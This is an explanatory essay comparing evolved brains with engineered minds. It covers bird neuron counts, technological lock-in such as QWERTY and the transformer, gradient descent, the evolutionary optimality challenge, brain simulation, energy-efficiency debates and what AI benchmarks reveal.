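Birds have the same basic kind of nerve cell as mammals but pack them differently. In *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species by breaking the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, which is much easier to count than intact tissue. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain is about the size of a walnut and a macaque's is about the size of a lemon, yet the macaw has more neurons in the part of its forebrain that corresponds to the cortex than the macaque has in its cortex.

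Bird neurons may also use less energy than mammalian neurons. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in the brains of awake pigeons and found that each neuron consumed about a third as much as an average mammalian neuron. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to smaller cells, warmer bodies or other causes. Other birds may differ from pigeons.

Parrots and crows pack neurons more densely than mammals do, so the density of mammalian brains is not a physical limit on brains made of living cells. These birds match monkeys in some tests of problem-solving, which suggests that their compact brains are not simply worse. But a brain with twice as many neurons does not necessarily process twice as much information. Smaller neurons may have room for fewer synapses, and large ones may combine information in ways that small ones cannot. Flight makes a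 light brain especially valuable, so birds may have gained more from compactness than mammals would.

Mammals can evolve denser brains too, since primates have more neurons than rodents with brains of the same size. This makes it less likely that all mammals are limited to large, widely spaced neurons. Birds and mammals may have evolved different trade-offs, or mammals may still lack some change in cell structure or brain layout that lets birds save space. Counting both synapses and neurons in birds and mammals with similar abilities would help distinguish these explanations.

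## The history of technology as evidence on lock-in

Engineers can copy a rival's part, but squid cannot acquire myelin from fish. Engineers can also keep an old machine running while they build its replacement, but no animal can live on its old nerve cells while it develops a better kind. Even with these advantages, most people still type on a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Economists call this lock-in if a better layout exists but people keep the old one because changing now takes too much money or effort, or has no workable intermediate steps.

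### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how a market can lock in to one technology even when every buyer chooses sensibly. In his model, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same thing. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of railways, which gain from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to.

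Suppose that buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each has to choose technology A or B. Half of them prefer A by 2 units and half prefer B by 2 units. Both kinds also gain 1 unit for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. If A has n_A adopters so far and B has n_B, the choices are worth:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 2 + n_A | n_B |
| Prefers B | n_A | 2 + n_B |

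Once A leads B by more than 2 adopters, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing.

Buyers follow their own taste until one technology leads by three buyers, assuming they also do so when both technologies offer them equal value. Until then, the lead rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes as a random walk between two barriers. From a level start, each technology wins half the time, and the market locks in after nine buyers on average. If the first two buyers prefer A, its chance of winning rises to five in six.

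Neither technology is better in this example, but a market can also lock in to the worse one, as Arthur (1983) pointed out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper that preceded the article. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 units plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 units plus 3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 buyers, A is worth 110. B would be worth 308 if they had all chosen it, but it is worth only 8 to the next buyer, who would still choose A if offered a subsidy of less than 102 units for B. As with the ab population in the two-gene example, whoever takes the first step towards the better design is worse off.

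Arthur's result depends on the assumption that the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they level off, both technologies may survive. He also assumed that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. A company that owned B might sell it at a loss until it had enough users, and much of the debate over real cases concerns how often companies manage this.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known case is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts how the American inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that print the letters kept jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Typists then began to learn touch typing on Remington's layout. Employers bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave new typists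 a reason to learn it too. By the 1890s, newer machines no longer needed the layout to prevent jams. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY anyway, because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His main evidence was a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak, a professor of education, had patented in the 1930s. In a US Navy trial during the Second World War, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout seemed to pay for itself within ten days of their returning to work.

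Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their article published in *Reason*, describes the trials. In the Navy trial, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists who got more QWERTY training improved by 28 percent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the trial himself.

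A 1956 government trial by Earle Strong gave the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, but they were matched, unlike the Navy's.

The trial ended the most serious attempt to replace QWERTY. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that the Navy had ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters before the Treasury blocked the purchase, and that by 1954 the government was considering the layout for all federal employees. Converting a typewriter had cost only about $5 in the 1930s, but each typist would have needed more than 100 hours of retraining.

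Whether those hours of retraining would have been worthwhile depends on how much faster Dvorak is. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, notes that ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put its speed advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. At 5 percent, a typist would recover 100 hours of retraining only after doing work that would have taken about 2,100 hours on QWERTY, or about two years at four hours a day. An experienced typist could therefore reasonably refuse to switch even if Dvorak is better.

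Galbraith and Kay also dispute that QWERTY was an accident. Sholes separated letters that often occur together when he arranged the ring of type bars. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have made neighbouring bars strike in succession 146 times with the 1873 layout, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's. QWERTY was thus an excellent design for a machine that is now obsolete, much as the recurrent laryngeal nerve takes a route that was short in an animal with no neck. Galbraith and Kay add that QWERTY is still at least as efficient as its rivals because common letter sequences alternate between the hands. This part of their case is weaker, since they counted only the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triplets.

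The evidence supports David's view that early events determined which layout people use, but not his view that the loss is large. Anyone can now change a computer's layout for free, and few people do. *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) reports that a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets. However, their subjects did not have to relearn a skill, which is the main difficulty in changing keyboard layouts.

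### Computer chips and the transformer

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes a similar argument about AI, that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change during training. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but training a large network requires enormous numbers of multiplications, and the processors of the time did them largely one after another.

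In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many of these multiplications at once. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worried that chips designed for existing neural networks would make it harder to try other approaches. She cited a 2019 paper on capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Developing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so few companies would build one for an unproven idea. The capsule network example shows that hardware can hold an idea back, but not that the idea was good. Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know how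 an idea would have fared on different hardware.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design that best suits current chips. Its central operation, called attention, compares each word or word fragment in a text with those before it. Chips can make these comparisons in parallel, but doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The main alternative is a recurrent network, which processes the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation, but the network can lose details that do not fit in the summary.

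Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 published releases by how they handle earlier text. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 combined different methods, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026, up to late September. Many of these hybrids only mix different kinds of attention. Among 11 leading models with downloadable weights, all kept some form of attention, and five also had recurrent layers, usually about three for each attention layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their designs in detail, so the survey has little information about their strongest models.

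Hybrids can do better than a standard transformer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model with 7 billion weights and replaced three quarters of its attention layers, those that looked only at nearby text, with recurrent ones. The hybrid reached the same score on a broad test of knowledge with 49 percent less training text. When both models used the same method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 percent on a test of finding and using information in long documents, and the original scored 70.9 percent. The hybrid was slightly worse on some programming tests. Merrill and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether such gains justify the cost and risk of switching.

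Lock-in is not the only reason attention has survived. *Priming* (2026) notes that models without it still do worse at recalling information from far back in a text. They store the earlier text in a summary of fixed size, which limits how much they can retain, whatever the chip. The Chinese company MiniMax went from a hybrid back to full attention, and later to a version in which attention for each word covers only part of the earlier text.

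The successful alternatives also suit existing hardware. Tan and colleagues describe how designers reformulated some recurrent layers as matrix calculations, which GPUs do well. The Olmo hybrid trained about as fast as the original. We would expect this if Hooker is right, but designers would want their models to run well on the chips they have even if no better idea were being neglected. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that specialised chips could hold back text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. But most text-diffusion models are transformers and run on the same chips, so they are a poor example of a design that hardware excludes.

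### Training as a local search

A neural network's weights also change by local search. A program measures the network's error on some examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Repeating this is called gradient descent. The process can stop at a local minimum, which is a local peak turned upside down.

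Gradient descent is much more efficient than random mutation because, as in Fisher's model, most of a random step is perpendicular to the direction of improvement. In a network with a billion weights, a random step typically makes about 1/32,000 as much progress as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time it goes the wrong way. But both methods are guided only by the effects of small changes to the current network.

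Early theory gave reasons to doubt that neural networks could be trained well. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three units can fit a set of examples belongs to a class of problems that probably have no fast general solution. Their result, like Kaznatcheev's results on fitness landscapes, is about the worst case. Many researchers also expected large networks to get stuck at poor local minima because so many weights could be wrong.

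Having many weights helps gradient descent avoid getting stuck at poor local minima. At a local minimum, the error curves upwards in every direction. If each direction had an independent even chance of curving up or down, a flat point in 20 dimensions would be a minimum only about one time in a million. Almost all the others would be saddle points, from which some direction leads down. Real directions are not independent, but in 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that flat points with high error are nearly always saddle points in large networks. Gradient descent can slow down near a saddle point, but it usually escapes.

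In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images labelled at random, so there was no pattern to learn. Gradient descent still found weights that fitted a standard set of 50,000 training images perfectly. Poor local minima did not stop it, although a network that has memorised random labels is useless on new images. They are a bigger problem in small networks. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed in 2018 that poor local minima are common in some networks with just enough units for their task, and that adding one or two units makes getting stuck much rarer.

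Good solutions are also less isolated than researchers had assumed. In 2018 two teams found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the error stayed low, much like the neutral networks of genotypes described earlier. In 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues reported that even straight paths can connect separately trained transformers, including versions of the language model GPT-2, with little or no rise in error once the networks' internal parts are lined up. Many solutions that look different are therefore the same solution with its parts rearranged.

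Earlier training can make a network worse at later learning when its task keeps changing, even if it rarely does so on a single fixed task. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler method. Networks kept their ability to learn if the program regularly reset a few little-used units to random values.

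These findings do not show that evolution avoids poor peaks. Engineers give networks more weights than they need and choose designs whose error changes smoothly with the weights, while a mutation can kill an embryo. Gradient descent also cannot change the design by adding an attention layer or replacing the chip, so even the best possible weights may belong to a poor design.

### How engineers leave a design behind

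People can pay for steps that make things worse at first. In the example where 100 buyers have already chosen A, someone could give the next 34 buyers a total of 1,785 units to choose B instead. The two technologies would then be equally attractive, and one more sale would put B ahead without further subsidy. After 103 purchases, the buyers of B would have received as much total value as they would have from A, and every later buyer would get more. A lineage cannot use its descendants' gains to cover its early losses, and it crosses a valley only through the chance processes described earlier. But an investor may not want to pay for the switch if rivals could sell B as soon as it became popular.

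Sometimes people fund the early stages of a technology because they want it for a different use. People who wanted better video games paid for the development of GPUs long before the chips were useful for neural networks. This needed no more foresight than the evolution of lungs did, because lungs too were useful at every stage.

Engineers can also combine parts from separate lineages. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the 11 leading models in the survey by Tan and colleagues, has 34 recurrent layers of a kind developed for the rival Kimi models and 11 attention layers based on a design from DeepSeek, another competitor. *Priming* describes a way to turn a trained transformer into a hybrid while keeping much of what it learned. Distantly related bacteria sometimes exchange genes, but a vertebrate has no comparable way to acquire a squid's retina.

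A design can fail in a simulation or a small trial without anyone depending on it. Merrill and colleagues compared hybrids and transformers at smaller sizes as well as training the full model. Engineers can also discard a design and start from scratch with the same purpose, whereas every animal has to develop from an embryo much like its parents'. But starting again is expensive. Hooker cites an estimate that a chip factory cost $7 billion in 2017, and a new kind of chip also needs software and people who know how to use it.

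A standard can be hard to change even when everyone knows how to build the alternative. Arthur's working paper uses the side of the road as an example, since a driver who switches alone gains nothing and may well crash. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters opposed changing, but the government later did it anyway, at a cost of about 628 million kronor, or 80 kronor per person, including work such as moving road signs and adapting buses. The switch succeeded because the government could make every driver change sides at once. Natural selection cannot coordinate a change like this, because a new mutation normally starts in a single animal.

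## Which limits on brains would bind an engineered mind

An engineered mind is an intelligent system designed by people or machines. It would escape some of the limits on brains because designers can cross fitness valleys on purpose, but other limits would remain because its parts would still take up space and use energy. To tell which limits would still apply, we need to know why the brain is not already better.

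### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed a test for drugs, genetic changes and other ways of enhancing people, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the test in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They accept altered trade-offs, differing values and evolutionary incapacity as the three kinds of answer.

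The trade-off between the brain's benefits and its energy use has changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses about 60 percent. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain could easily have done more harm than good. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads. Many people now have plenty of food, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so slightly more brain growth before birth might help today even if it was harmful in the past. Plentiful food is not a good reason to think that people could safely sleep less, however, because sleep also has functions other than saving energy, and researchers do not understand them well.

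People may also value things that selection does not favour, such as contraception. Greater compassion might be another example, if it benefited a group but made the compassionate person easier to exploit. An engineered mind need not reproduce, so to make it better at mathematics, its designer could sacrifice almost anything that helps an animal survive.

Evolutionary incapacity includes the local peaks and missing variation described earlier. Bostrom and colleagues doubt, for example, that any organism could have evolved high-performance silicon chips, however useful they would have been. Evolution may also have had too little time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or roughly 230,000 years in humans, to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it.

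An incapacity answers the challenge only if it rules out every way of getting the same benefit. Suppose a memory pill contains a molecule that no cell can make. If cells could have improved memory just as much by making more of a natural substance, we still don't know why they don't, and the pill may well have a hidden drawback. Mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

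Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the test assumes organisms are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that anyone who overrates natural designs will merely be too cautious about changing them. That is a good defence of a safety test for medicine, but it is less helpful for predicting what machines could do, because overrating natural designs would make brains look closer to their limits than they are.

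### Which limits carry over

The table compares four ways of producing a better mind. Gene editing changes chosen parts of an embryo's DNA. A simulated human brain is a computer program that reproduces the activity of a particular person's neurons and connections. A newly designed system need not resemble a brain.

| Limit | Natural selection | Gene editing | Simulated human brain | Newly designed system |
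|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing paths | Applies | Weaker, because editors can make several changes at once | Weaker, because intermediate versions need not survive | Mostly absent, though switching designs can be expensive |
| Pleiotropy | Applies | Weaker if an edit acts only in the brain | No genes, but one circuit may serve several abilities | No genes, but one part may have several jobs |
| Embryonic layout | Applies | Applies | Copied from the original brain | Absent |
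| Wiring | Applies | Applies | Uses memory and data links instead of space in the skull | Applies in another form |
| Slow conduction | Applies | Applies to any ordinary nerve cell | Absent | Absent |
| Channel noise | Applies | Applies | Optional | Absent, but electronics have other noise |
| Energy | Limited by food | Limited by food, now often plentiful | Limited by electricity and cooling | Limited by electricity and cooling |

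In the two-gene example, an editor could change ab directly to AB without producing the less fit Ab or aB. But the editor would have to know that AB was better, and the edited embryo would still have to develop into a working body. To turn the retina around, the editor would also have to find every other change the new eye needed.

Wiring affects all four, but far less severely in a machine that can be as big as a building. Light travels 100 metres through a glass fibre in about half a microsecond. The fastest axons take about a millisecond, 2,000 times as long, to carry a signal 10 centimetres.

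### A simulated human brain

Nobody has mapped a human brain in enough detail to simulate it, but it is possible to work out which limits a simulation would keep. Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel along an axon between two regions of the original brain. The program replaces this travel with a delay, delivering the signal 10 milliseconds later in simulated time. If the computer runs 1,000 times faster than the brain, the delay lasts only 10 microseconds in real time. Every other process speeds up by the same factor, so the simulated person would have the same thoughts in the same order, but would get through almost three years of thinking in a day.

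The programmers could also delete the delay, but the rest of the brain is adapted to it. If a brain sends commands to the larynx 5 milliseconds early to allow for the laryngeal nerve's detour, the commands would arrive too early without the detour, and the brain would have to relearn the timing.

Running a simulated brain faster would not change its inherited circuit plan. Each half of the brain would still mostly control the opposite side of the simulated body. If the original person could hold only seven digits in mind, the copy would have the same limit at any speed. Programmers could try to improve the plan by adding neurons or changing connections, and go back to an earlier version if a change failed. This would let them cross a fitness valley, but they would still need to know which distant design to aim for.

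Running the simulation much faster than a real brain would be difficult on existing kinds of computer. In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain has about 200 trillion synapses, each active about once every two seconds. That is 100 trillion synaptic operations per second, which a single GPU from 2021 could match. But that GPU had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the strengths of the synapses.

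The computer also has to fetch all the connection strengths, about 10^15 bits, for each step of the simulation. Cannell estimates that moving them 3 centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, so 100 steps per second would require 300 kilowatts. If 1,000 copies of the same brain shared each fetch, the power needed would fall to 300 watts per copy. He therefore expects that about 1,000 GPUs, each using about a kilowatt in total, could run 1,000 copies at ordinary human speed, but not one copy at 1,000 times that speed. The saving would shrink as the copies learned different things, because their connections would no longer be the same.

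These figures could be far too low. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report that a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations for each second of activity, while an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies the second figure by 1,000 to 10,000. Simulating 100 billion neurons would therefore take between 10^14 and about 10^21 calculations per second. The largest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need to preserve a person's abilities.

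### How close brains are to physical limits

Hofman argues that human evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. He sees no way to improve the brain through a series of small changes within the existing body plan, because changes that help one aspect of its performance harm another. His argument is about primate brains made of neurons, and his estimate of their largest useful size, 3,500 cubic centimetres, is uncertain even for them. Size is also a poor guide to ability, since Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, which means size accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation.

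Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks brains are far from optimal. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes his estimate that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature, because of the energy neurons spend pumping ions after each signal. Cannell reports that Yudkowsky also regards the brain's software as a badly organised patchwork.

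The physical limit in question comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain using 10 watts could in principle erase more than 10^21 bits per second, millions of times the number of its synaptic operations.

Cannell thinks this comparison is misleading because a synaptic operation involves much more than erasing one bit. He treats it as a multiplication with a precision of up to 8 bits. A synapse represents numbers by the amount of charge that flows, and because the flow varies randomly, it needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach that precision. He calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total, and its wiring about 1 watt. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption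 at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of roughly ten of the limit for its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes both parts of the calculation. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure of about 6,000 for a synapse. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of their signals into heat, and that nobody knows whether the alternatives will ever be practical. This is a much weaker claim than saying that physics sets the limit, because it depends on what engineers can invent.

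Cannell's estimate for wiring has another problem. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy the bit to the next. This gives a minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The physicist Steven Byrnes objected that in a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once, so there is no chain of copies. Another critic calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable 100 metres long could carry 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well below Cannell's minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that the organiser of a contest on these questions, who had been sympathetic to Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

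The cable is a counterexample to the general rule, but it is far too thick to use inside a brain or a chip. Cannell may still be right that very small wires of the usual kind cannot become much more efficient. His comparison with electronics also does not depend on the tile model. In 2021, a GPU needed about 300 watts to perform roughly as many operations as he thinks a brain performs on 10 watts.

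Even if brains use energy very efficiently, machines don't need to be as efficient. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a bird flies further than an aeroplane on the same energy, but aeroplanes are faster and fuel is cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine using a kilowatt costs about $880 a year to power, much less than a salary in a rich country. Another reader, responding to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, suggested that a machine could be the size of a factory.

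Machines could also use methods that are too slow for neurons. People recognise a picture in a tenth of a second to a second, which allows about 10 to 100 successive steps of 10 milliseconds. A method that needed 1,000 steps would take 10 seconds in a brain, too long to spot a predator, but a chip doing one step per nanosecond would finish in a microsecond. Cannell answers that such methods often waste energy by moving data back and forth, so brain-like designs that compute where the data is stored will usually do better. That may be true of vision, but nobody has shown it for reasoning in general.

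### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Some philosophers and engineers have argued that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence may be weak evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone wondering about the question would live on a planet where it did.

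How much the evolution of intelligence on Earth reveals about how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if each of us were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this is common or rare, so our finding the same doesn't favour either possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours theories with more observers like us. This makes it overwhelmingly probable that intelligence evolves easily. But the same reasoning makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many such observers if there was any chance that it did, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption.

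Better evidence comes from animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but both lineages evolved complex learning and memory. Crows and elephants are also clever. Such abilities therefore seem fairly easy to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestors, so the evolution of neurons themselves could have been extremely unlikely. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

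The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. If intelligence requires several "hard" steps, each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. If there are many steps, intelligence therefore usually appears very late. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 percent of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even if human intelligence was easy to evolve, the highest level that evolution could reach from there could be only slightly above it.

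Engineers could not simply rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any time, mostly in insects and other small animals. To simulate a billion years of their activity in one year, using the simplest model of a neuron, a computer would need to perform about 10^37 calculations per second. That is 10 billion billion times the speed of the largest supercomputers, although engineers could skip most of the work, such as evolving immune systems.

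### What AI systems show

AI developers have made capable systems without repeating evolution. In July 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Yet AI systems can fail at things people find easy. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models simple questions about pictures, such as whether two circles overlapped, and the models averaged 58 percent. Newer models do much better, but they are still weak at vision.

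Developers rarely publish how much energy they use to train their strongest models, but Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, this comes to about 22 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. A brain using 15 watts, Hofman's figure, consumes about 2,600 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, so training took over 8,000 times as much energy. But Meta can copy the trained model with very little energy, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

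The model also learned from more than 15 trillion words and word fragments, whereas a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. But words are only part of the information a child learns from. At Cannell's figure of 10 bits per word, the training text contained about 10^14 bits, and he estimates that a person takes in about ten times as much through the senses in a lifetime, even after compression. People also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, so part of what they know may not come from experience.

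When a machine outperforms people, it can be unclear which limit on brains it has escaped. In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero's strength could come from its speed, the amount of practice, its energy supply or a better way of learning, and it also did not have to run a body.

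To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could limit AlphaZero to 180,000 games, or add random errors to its calculations to imitate noisy neurons. The BabyLM competition similarly limits language models to 100 million words of training text, about what a child hears. A simulated human brain would allow the clearest test of speed, because researchers could run the same brain faster and see which problems it could solve in a fixed time.
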